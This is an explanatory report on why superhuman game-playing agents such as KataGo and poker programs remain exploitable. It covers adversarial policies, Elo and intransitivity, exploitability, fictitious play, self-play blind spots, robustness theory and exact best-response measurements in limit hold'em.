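# Superhuman skill and exploitable weaknesses in learned AI agents

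## Strength against ordinary opponents and loss to the worst opponent

A learned game-playing agent is a program that gets its skill from experience, often by playing against itself, rather than from strategies a programmer wrote. Since 2016, such agents have beaten leading human players at Go, poker and several video games. Researchers have also found that some of them lose repeatedly to opponents that play badly by any ordinary standard but steer the game towards one of the agent's weaknesses.

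The clearest case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays well above the level of the best professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacking program that won 97% of its games against KataGo at that level. The attacker then played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice, also beat the attacker, and the project's *Human games* page has the record.

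An agent's average-case performance is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case performance is how well it does against the most damaging opponent. KataGo performs extremely well in the average case but very badly in the worst case.

### What "superhuman" measures

An agent is called superhuman if, on average, it is stronger than the best humans in ordinary play under stated conditions, such as a fixed amount of computation per move. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) follows this common usage when it refers to superhuman performance in games "as measured against top professionals". An agent can meet this definition without being unbeatable.

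The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which gives each player a single number r. The predicted chance that player i beats player j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. On the chess scale, a player with a 400-point lead is predicted to win about ten games in eleven. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was unexpected.

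Top professionals rarely play long matches against Go programs, so researchers estimate a program's rating indirectly, from its results against other programs. Wang and colleagues started with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of games against the strongest human, although 20 straight wins only support a figure of about 83% with 95% confidence. This assumption put ELF OpenGo at least 400 points above the top-ranked player, whose rating was 3,845. They then used matches between programs to rate the KataGo network they meant to attack. They estimate that it plays at about 2,738 points, the level of a weak professional, when it doesn't look ahead, becomes superhuman beyond roughly 128 search steps per move, and reaches about 4,500 points at 512.

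Each link in this chain depends on transitivity, the assumption that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when this assumption fails, Elo still settles on one set of ratings for any fixed schedule of matches, but different schedules can produce different ratings for the same players. The difference can be large. If the KataGo attacker played only KataGo, its 97% win rate would place it about 600 points above KataGo, and so above every living human, even though it plays at a novice level against the public.

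*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that Elo's prediction error can rise quickly when near-copies of one agent join the pool of rated agents. This is a concern for the KataGo estimate because part of it comes from games among KataGo's successive networks.

People close to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, told *Scientific American* in 2024 (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard called human robustness. An agent meets it if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over for some moves and without hindsight, would reliably do much better.

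### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory makes the worst case exact, at least for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let v(π, σ) be the average score of strategy π against strategy σ. The best response to π, written b(π), is the opposing strategy that holds π to its lowest score. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain average score whatever the opponent does, and that score is the value of the game, v*. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a strategy falls short of it:

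exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

The result is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than the value of the game. It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium strategy. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) instead defines exploitability as the attacker's best score minus its score at equilibrium, which gives the same number in a zero-sum game. When the players have different roles, such as moving first or second, researchers often average over the roles. The game values then cancel, so researchers can compute exploitability without knowing v*.

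In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against a player who always chooses scissors, it wins half the rounds with rock and loses a quarter with paper, gaining 0.25 a round on average. Against a player who always chooses paper, it loses half the rounds with rock and wins a quarter with scissors, losing 0.25 a round on average. It breaks even against a player who always chooses rock. Always playing paper is therefore the best response to this agent, and the agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

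If this agent joins a league with nine players who always choose scissors and one who always chooses paper, and all players meet equally often, the agent comes first, averaging +0.20 a round. The scissors players average +0.075. The paper player comes last at −0.875, yet it beats the agent in every long match. Without the paper player, the league table would not show this weakness. The agent beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats the agent. Such a cycle is called a non-transitivity, and the Go attacker is part of one too.

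The only unexploitable strategy here is to play all three moves equally often. It scores zero against every opponent and would have finished tenth of eleven in the agent's place. An equilibrium strategy protects its player but is not designed to exploit opponents' mistakes. Timbers and colleagues saw the same thing in Leduc poker, a simplified version of poker, where a near-equilibrium player won only 30% of the reward available against a badly flawed opponent.

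Real leagues show a similar pattern. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 hand-written programs, mostly from two competitions held around 2000, and had them play 1,000-round matches. These programs try to predict each other, so they can exploit regularities in each other's play.

| Program | Average score per match | Average loss to its worst opponent in the league |
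| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg | +288 | 4 |
| Phasenbott | +232 | 112 |
| Shofar | +152 | 17 |

By the first column alone, Phasenbott ranks well above Shofar. Greenberg has the highest score in the league and loses almost nothing to any other member, so a high average does not have to come with a large weakness. But a league contains only a limited set of attackers. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms specifically against each program, the average worst loss rose from 316 to 420. They conclude that neither average return nor exploitability is enough alone. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for measuring exploitability: tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but are themselves exploitable.

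### How a Go program learns, and how an attacker studies it

KataGo learns by self-play, that is, from games against copies of itself. David Wu described the method in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), and it follows the recipe of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network looks at the board and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives each possible next move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. (Many writers speak of a policy network and a value network even where, as here, one network does both jobs.)

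The program runs a tree search before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the one with the highest probability. The search explores possible continuations one step at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves through the continuations explored so far. At every branch, the search chooses a move by combining the average value found below it with a bonus, which is larger for moves the policy rates as more probable and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. Each step is called a visit, or playout, and the amount of search is measured in visits. With one visit, the program plays straight from the network. KataGo is superhuman with far fewer than 4,096 visits.

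Search and learning improve each other. KataGo trains the policy to imitate the moves that search selected and the value output to predict who won. The better network then guides search in the next round of games. In the original training run, a new network replaced the old one only after winning at least 100 of 200 test games against it, which tested average performance against a closely related network.

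Wang and colleagues froze one copy of KataGo, the victim, so that it could not learn during the attack, and trained a second program, the adversary, on games against it. In the game, the adversary may only place stones or pass, like any player. During its search, it can also query the victim, which means running the victim's network on any position and seeing the outputs, without reading the network's internal weights. It uses these outputs to predict the victim's replies. As Timbers and colleagues point out, freezing one player turns a two-player game into a single-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a best response. The performance of the response it finds gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better attacker may exist.

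In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter questioned whether this kind of contest is fair. The commenter imagined someone querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line, and thought it "pretty borderline" whether that person had beaten Carlsen. Another replied that studying an opponent's games with a computer is normal preparation. The objection is a good one if the question is who plays better Go. It matters less to anyone who relies on the program, because developers usually release an agent with fixed weights, and anyone who can run a copy can query it in the same way.

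### Why exploitability needs a second measure

In chess and Go, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. A best response to the first agent wins every game by repeating that line, and a best response to the second also wins every game. Both agents are therefore maximally exploitable, even though the first is a much better player. Exact exploitability is also infeasible to compute for a serious Go program, because the game has around 10^170 positions.

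The two agents do differ in how hard it is to find the winning line. Attack cost measures this difficulty as the computation or human effort needed to find a winning exploit. Tseng and colleagues give a formal version under the name "training-compute robustness". For a given win rate, say 50%, the attack cost is the least training computation that produces an adversary with at least that win rate, where the adversary may use no more computation per move than the victim. Dividing by the computation used to train the victim gives a relative cost.

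Training an attacker to win half its games against the victim never requires more than 100% of the victim's training compute, because anyone can repeat the victim's training and get an equal. Only a figure well below 100% suggests a specific weakness. To rule out an attacker that is simply a better player, Wang and colleagues also require that some opponent the victim beats can beat the attacker.

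By these standards, attacking KataGo took little compute. Wang and colleagues spent about 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) on their main adversary, which they put at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier adversary, which worked only against KataGo playing with little or no search, used 0.13%. These percentages are rough, and Tseng and colleagues later used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute that put the main adversary at 10%. The main adversary trained on fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo did, but many of those games took a lot of compute because the victim was searching deeply.

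### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the gap between average-case and worst-case performance is a lasting feature of learned systems. On this view, training makes an agent good at the situations it meets, and a stronger agent has different weaknesses that are about as easy to find. If so, newly developed attacks on each new version should keep succeeding with a small fraction of the compute used to train it.

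The rival hypothesis is that the gap is temporary. Better training removes the easiest weaknesses first, and attacks become harder until they are impractical, even if some losing line always exists in principle. If scale alone is enough, newer agents should become harder to attack without any special defence. If dedicated work is needed, only agents trained to resist attacks should improve. Wang and colleagues doubted that scale alone would be enough, but thought it plausible that much more training on attacks could make KataGo computationally infeasible to exploit.

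An attack can become more expensive in absolute terms without becoming more expensive relative to training. If developers spend ten times as much on training and the attack still costs 10% of that amount, the attacker must also spend ten times as much. This makes the new agent safer from hobbyists, but it doesn't weaken the first hypothesis.

Under both hypotheses, an agent can also learn to defeat an attack it has already seen, so old attacks that stop working do not help to choose between the hypotheses. The informative test is an adaptive attack, which someone develops against the agent after its defence is in place. A success that takes little effort proves that the agent is easy to exploit, but a failure may only mean that the attackers searched badly, because the measured effort is always an upper bound on the least effort an attack needs.

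## What theory says about strong agents with weak spots

Game theory and learning theory both help explain why training can produce a strong agent with a serious weakness. The game-theoretic results cover what self-play converges to and under which conditions. The results from learning theory cover the extra data and parameters a system needs to withstand an attacker rather than just handle typical inputs.

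### Cycling and fictitious play

In its simplest form, self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the version before it. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock. The second version learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor every round, so a developer who compares only consecutive versions sees constant improvement. But the fourth version is no better than the first, and every version has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

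A player who picks one of the past versions at random before each round is much harder to exploit. After three, six or nine versions, this mixture plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy. The mixture matches the equilibrium only because all wins are worth the same. If rock earns 2 points for beating scissors, the equilibrium becomes 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The versions still cycle in the same order, so the mixture still plays each move a third of the time, and an opponent who always chooses rock gains a third of a point per round on average.

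Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, fixes this. In each round, both players choose a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence of moves in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. The runs get longer because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh.

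| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The average strategy approaches equilibrium, but the current strategy never does. Even after 90,000 rounds, each player is repeating a single move, and knowing this would let an opponent win every round.

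Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that when each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's past play, their average strategies become unexploitable in the limit in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If every strategy is a best response at some point during a long enough stretch of play, the accumulated scores stay close together. Otherwise, some strategy is never a best response, and the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds.

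The theorem requires a zero-sum game and exact best responses to the full record of past play. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Lloyd Shapley in 1964 found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

Robinson's theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and recent work has shown that it can be very slow. Researchers measure the remaining error by the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The classical analysis guarantees only that the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds and m and n are the numbers of strategies available to the two players. With ten strategies each, halving this bound takes about 260,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), as in rock-paper-scissors.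 Daskalakis and Pan (2014) refuted this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* for the case where an adversary breaks ties between equally good moves. Yuanhao Wang then built a game with ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the rate is still only t^(−1/3).

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. For k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. No single power of t therefore bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. These games are built to be difficult, and nobody has shown that Go or poker resembles them, but they show that averaging isn't guaranteed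 to remove an agent's weaknesses in reasonable time in every game.

Some games have a range of equilibrium strategies, such as every mixture that plays one of two actions between 25% and 75% of the time. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in a class of such games, the average strategy approaches this range but never settles on one point in it. The strategy's exploitability still falls to zero, but a developer who waits for the strategy to stop changing could wait forever.

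### How neural self-play departs from the theorem

A program like KataGo breaks several of Robinson's conditions. It trains on games between copies of its current network, so it responds to recent play rather than to the whole history. Its developers release the latest network rather than an average of all past ones. Each update moves the network only partway towards a best response, using only positions that came up in its games.

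Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested how much two of these departures matter by adding flaws to an exact version of fictitious play. With noisy best responses, results were worse but still improved over time. When they gave recent strategies a fixed, larger weight in the average, progress seemed to level off. So forgetting old opponents appears to do more lasting harm than responding to them imperfectly.

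Gradient-based learning, which adjusts a strategy in small steps, can cycle too. Martin and Sandholm (2023) give a minimal example in *ApproxED*. One player picks a number x, the other picks a number y, and the first player's payoff is x·y. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players adjust their numbers at the same time, each in the direction that currently improves their own payoff, they circle this point and slowly spiral outwards. With steps of size η, their squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step.

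Breaking the conditions does not always lead to bad results. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared training methods over more than 7,000 runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Methods based on fictitious play and its relatives did not outperform ordinary self-play with carefully tuned standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The successful algorithms limit the size of each update and reward some randomness, both of which can dampen cycles. The games have millions of distinct situations but are still far smaller than Go.

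### How much of a real game is cyclic

Whether self-play goes in cycles also depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part, in which the result is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out on average.

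Suppose A beats B by 0.5 points on average, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. An agent's rating is its average result against all three agents, counting its result against itself as zero, so A is rated 0.1, B is rated 0 and C is rated −0.1. A has the highest rating but loses to C, which has the lowest. The predicted margin is the difference between two agents' ratings, so A should beat B by 0.1, B should beat C by 0.1 and A should beat C by 0.2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4.

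Self-play relies on the transitive part, because it assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two games they chose for being highly non-transitive. One was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide coins among several areas and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. With the same number of training steps for each method, self-play did worst in both games, and the best method trained a population of agents to exploit each other. The comparison is a little unfair to self-play, which ends with one agent while the other methods end with many. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, it slightly beat two of the three other methods in Blotto but still came last in the other game.

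They also point out that studying a limited set of agents cannot rule out a cycle, because the agent that would complete the cycle may be missing from the set.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that skill level. There are few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well, but a huge variety of ways to play moderately well. Cycles should therefore become rarer as players approach perfect play.

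"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top is very wide, meaning that strategies of intermediate skill can form very long cycles in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof relies on the fact that players in a long game can signal to each other through their moves before the result is decided. It uses a large set of strategies, each with an identification number, and a shared table that lists which strategy beats which. The players first encode their numbers in the placement of their stones, then look up the result in the table and play to produce it. Since the table can contain any results, it can contain a cycle of any length up to the number of strategies. In Go, half the board gives each player room to encode about 1,000 bits, so the game contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play these strategies.

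The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, and included programs that try to lose. All the real games they tested, including Go on a 3×3 board, showed the spinning-top shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in real-world chess, including in a direct count of three-way cycles.

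On a simple reading, this work predicts that a superhuman Go program is near the tip of the top, where only other excellent players could beat it. Wang and colleagues point out that the attack on KataGo contradicts this prediction, because the attacker beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues also describe an idealised game made of layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all cycles stay inside a layer. In such a game, KataGo, its attacker and the amateur would have to share one layer because they form a cycle. Professionals would be in that layer too, since they beat the amateur and lose to KataGo, so it would cover nearly the whole range of human skill.

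The spinning-top hypothesis can still hold in a weaker form despite the attack on KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues present the layers as a simplification, and their measurements describe typical agents in a broad sample. An attacker trained against one frozen program is very unusual, and random sampling would probably miss it. KataGo may also be much further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that training can find very weak, highly exploitable strategies that beat the current opponents. The Go results show that an agent can beat every human without reaching the region where cycles disappear.

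The hypothesis is also part of the case for league training, in which developers keep a varied set of opponents for the agent to face. In the paper's simulations, small populations of agents cycled through strategies, while populations above a critical size almost always reached the strongest one.

### Positions that self-play avoids

Cycling alone does not explain a Go program's weakness. Go is a game of perfect information, meaning that both players see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information. Heinrich and Silver note that repeatedly computing a best response to the latest strategy works in these games, although it generally fails in poker.

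Correct play spreads backwards from the end of the game. Suppose each new version of an agent chooses the best move in every possible position, given how the previous version would continue. The first new version plays correctly wherever one move remains. The second therefore plays correctly wherever two moves remain, and so on until the whole game is correct.

This argument requires updates in every possible position, including those that never occur in a game between two sensible players. Go has far too many positions for that, so in practice the network learns from the positions in its own games and generalises to the rest. If it misjudges a certain kind of position and both copies avoid the moves that lead there, no game produces the evidence that would correct the error. Both copies also share the error, so neither can exploit it in the other.

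Rare positions also have little influence on training. Let q be the share of training positions that belong to some unusual type:

average error = (1 − q) × error in usual positions + q × error in unusual positions

Suppose one position in a million is unusual, and the network is wrong in 1% of the usual positions and all of the unusual ones. Its average error is then 1.0001%. Correcting the weakness completely would lower that average by about 0.0001 percentage points. An attacker who can steer the game into the unusual positions raises the error from about 1% to 100%.

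Self-play is unlikely to find such a trap by chance. If a trap requires ten particular moves and self-play chooses each of them 1% of the time, the full sequence occurs once in 10^20 games. Many sequences may lead to similar positions, which would improve the odds, but they can still be far too low. Search is of limited help because it mostly follows moves that the policy output already favours. When it reaches an unusual position, it relies on the same mistaken value output.

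Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find exploits that are easy to discover, and the agent then learns to resist them. The remaining weaknesses should be ones that self-play rarely meets. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of the agent can still find them because it is rewarded for any move that makes that particular agent lose, whereas self-play favors moves that work against a competent opponent.

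Heinrich and Silver found evidence in Leduc poker that narrow experience can leave an agent exploitable. They compared their method, a neural version of fictitious play, with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that always favors the move with the highest current estimated value. DQN's self-play games covered a narrow range of situations, and its strategy was highly exploitable. Even the average of its past strategies did not approach equilibrium. Their method played from a slowly changing average strategy, its games covered a steadier mix of situations, and it came close to equilibrium. The two methods differed in more than coverage, so the experiment supports the argument but can't separate the effect of coverage from the other differences.

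### The price of robustness in learning theory

Researchers have studied a similar problem in classifiers, which assign inputs such as images to categories. In the usual setting, an attacker can change each feature of an input, such as a pixel's brightness, by up to a small amount ε. A robust classifier still gives the right answer after any such change.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that robustness can require many more training examples. In their main model an input x has d features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

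x = y·θ + σ·z

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers the learner must find, z is random noise, and σ is its strength. Even with quite strong noise, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Learning a robust classifier requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d with any learning algorithm, and this many are enough up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a variance of 40. A classifier that uses one example as its estimate of θ gets about 0.7% of ordinary inputs wrong. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.25, a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the same classifier gets about 75% of the attacked inputs wrong, because 10,000 small shifts in the worst direction add up. Averaging six examples gives a better estimate of θ and reduces the error under attack to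 about 0.5%. When the number of features is large, increasing it a hundredfold means that about ten times as many examples are needed for accuracy under attack, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

The size of the gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse a model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value removes the attacker's small changes, so a classifier that does this first can learn robustly from a single example. A Go board is also discrete, since each point is either empty or holds a stone. But KataGo's attacker wins by reaching unfamiliar legal positions, so this theorem is at most an analogy for Go.

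Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, look at the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A model with a small L cannot change its answer sharply after a small change to the input. For n training examples with d features each and a model with p parameters, they prove that any model which fits noisy data more closely than the noise level satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

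L ≥ √(n·d / p)

Fitting n examples, each with d input values, takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n·d. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. By this formula, about 60,000 parameters are enough to fit the images, but a smooth fit takes about 47 million. With only 60,000 parameters, the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the model's output can change as its input changes, has to be at least about 28. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a smooth fit actually takes fewer parameters than the formula gives, because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

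This result gives some support to the idea that scale can help, since a model that is too small cannot be smooth. But it gives only a necessary condition, so a large model can still be very uneven. The bound also depends on n/p, the ratio of training examples to parameters, so it stays the same if developers increase both in the same proportion.

In these results, robustness is harder to achieve but compatible with accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where the two conflict even with unlimited data. One input feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the rest are weak features, each only slightly related to the label. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted towards the correct label by 0.03 standard deviations, their average identifies the label correctly 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each weak feature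 by 0.06 standard deviations can reverse these shifts, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

A classifier can avoid this by using only the strong feature, but its ordinary accuracy then falls to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable. If the strong feature is correct with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy (δ = 0.01) can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

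This conflict need not arise in Go. In the example, the attacker alters the evidence while the correct label stays the same, and no single reliable feature determines that label. In Go, the attacker's moves create a new position, and the rules determine which side would win it under perfect play. This corresponds to p = 1, where the bound imposes no restriction. A player who judged every position correctly would be right both in ordinary games and under attack. A network may still have to give up some strength in ordinary games to handle rare positions, because its size is limited.

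### From existence to attack cost

None of these theorems measures how hard a weakness is to find. Two agents could each play perfectly unless the opponent opens with one secret sequence of left-or-right choices, after which the agent resigns. If the first agent's sequence is 10 choices long, an attacker can find it by trying every sequence, which takes at most 1,024 games. If the second agent's sequence is 100 choices long, the same search would take about 10^30 games. Both agents do extremely well against ordinary opponents, but only the first is easy to attack in practice.

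The theorems do not imply that the gap is permanent either. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough data makes a classifier robust, and by Robinson's theorem, exploitability falls to zero in the limit. The constructions of Abernethy and colleagues show that this convergence can be slower in the worst case, but exploitability still falls to zero. Perfect play exists in Go, so the rules of the game do not force a strong program to have a weakness. Experiments must determine how much effort it takes to find and remove the weaknesses of an actual agent.

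## Poker: measuring how much a program can lose

Poker offers the most precise evidence on how much a strong program can lose to its worst opponent. In the smaller variants of poker, researchers can compute a best response exactly, which gives a program's true exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent wins beyond the value of the game. In Go, they know only how much the attackers trained so far can win.

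### The game and the unit

Most of this research uses the two-player form of Texas hold'em. At the start of each hand, one player puts a forced bet called the big blind into the pot, and the other puts in half as much. Each player gets two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow, with three public cards appearing before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their private cards and the public cards wins. The players swap positions after every hand.

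In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet, and the game has about 10^14 decision points. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The competition version, in which both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, has more than 10^160 decision points and is close to Go in size.

Researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, which this report calls "units". A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 units in one position and 500 in the other, or 750 on average. Professionals aim to win about 50 units.

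### Counterfactual regret minimization and abstraction

A good decision in poker depends on which cards the opponent may hold. The opponent's bets give clues, but what a bet reveals depends on the opponent's strategy, which depends in turn on how the first player bets. Most strong poker programs have dealt with this circularity through counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2008. It works as follows:

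1. At every decision point, the program starts by giving each legal action the same probability.
2. It plays this strategy against itself and calculates what each action would win on average if the player took it there and then continued as before. It weights the result by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, and ignores how likely the player's own choices are to do so. This makes the value counterfactual: it describes a player who was trying to get there.
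3. It subtracts the average value of the current mix of actions from the value of each action. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action, and the program adds it to a running total.
4. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or equally if no total is positive, and returns to step 2.

Suppose a player facing a bet folds, calls and raises equally often. Folding loses 3 chips on average, calling wins 1 and raising wins 2. The mix averages 0, so the regrets are −3, +1 and +2, and in the next round the player calls a third of the time and raises two-thirds of the time. The opponent's strategy has also changed, so folding still loses 3, but calling now breaks even and raising loses 3. The new mix averages −2, so the new regrets are −1, +2 and −1. If both rounds carry equal weight, the total regrets are −4, +3 and +1, and the player now calls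 three-quarters of the time and raises a quarter of the time.

The strategy keeps shifting like this, as it does in fictitious play, so the program's final strategy is the average over all rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, the bound on its exploitability after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T. The method produces a table of probabilities for every decision point and doesn't need a neural network.

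No computer can store such a table for no-limit hold'em, so designers first build a smaller game, called an abstraction. They group private hands of similar strength and treat each group as one hand. They also allow only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all-in (every remaining chip). CFR then solves this smaller game. During play, the program translates the real cards and bets into the closest ones in the abstraction and looks up its next action. The guarantee of low exploitability covers only the smaller game, so a real opponent can profit from any distinction the abstraction ignores.

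### Exact worst cases in limit hold'em

Once a program's strategy is fixed, finding the best response takes one pass through the game. For limit hold'em, with 9.17 × 10^17 states, that pass would take ten years even at three billion states a second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a much faster method that follows only the public events, meaning bets and shared cards, and evaluates all 1,326 private hands together at each point. This works because the program's actions can't depend on its opponent's private cards. With some further speedups, the calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

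Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, beat a team of professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. Johanson (2016) calls this the first computer victory over professionals in a meaningful poker match. Johanson and colleagues measured the five strategies Polaris drew on and found that a perfect opponent would win between 227 and 264 units against each. That is about five times what a professional hopes to win, and a third of what a player would lose by folding every hand. The figure for Polaris as a whole may differ, because they measured the strategies one at a time.

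Polaris is the clearest early case in poker of a program that beat experts and had a large measured weakness. The programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had similar weaknesses, and match results did little to reveal them. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
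| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean and PULPO did about equally well against Rockhopper, but PULPO was three times as exploitable. PULPO also won the competition's other event, which rewarded winning as much as possible from the whole field.

These figures apply to an opponent who knows the program's entire strategy. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without that knowledge could win even the 135 units available against Hyperborean.

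The exact measure also let Johanson and colleagues test different ways to build these programs. Finer abstractions consistently lowered exploitability. When CFR ran for longer on the same abstraction, exploitability in the real game dropped quickly at first and then crept upwards, even as it kept falling inside the abstraction. They compare this to overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

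In 2015 a program called Cepheus nearly eliminated this weakness in limit hold'em by solving the full game to a very close approximation, without grouping different hands together. Its strategy takes up 11 terabytes and required more than 900 processor-years to compute, as Lisý and Bowling (2016) recount in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Cepheus's creators put its exploitability at just under one unit per hand, and called the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell such a small loss from bad luck. The best measured figure had fallen from 227 units to about 1 in seven years. But this required a game small enough to solve as a whole, and a method aimed directly at reducing the worst-case loss.

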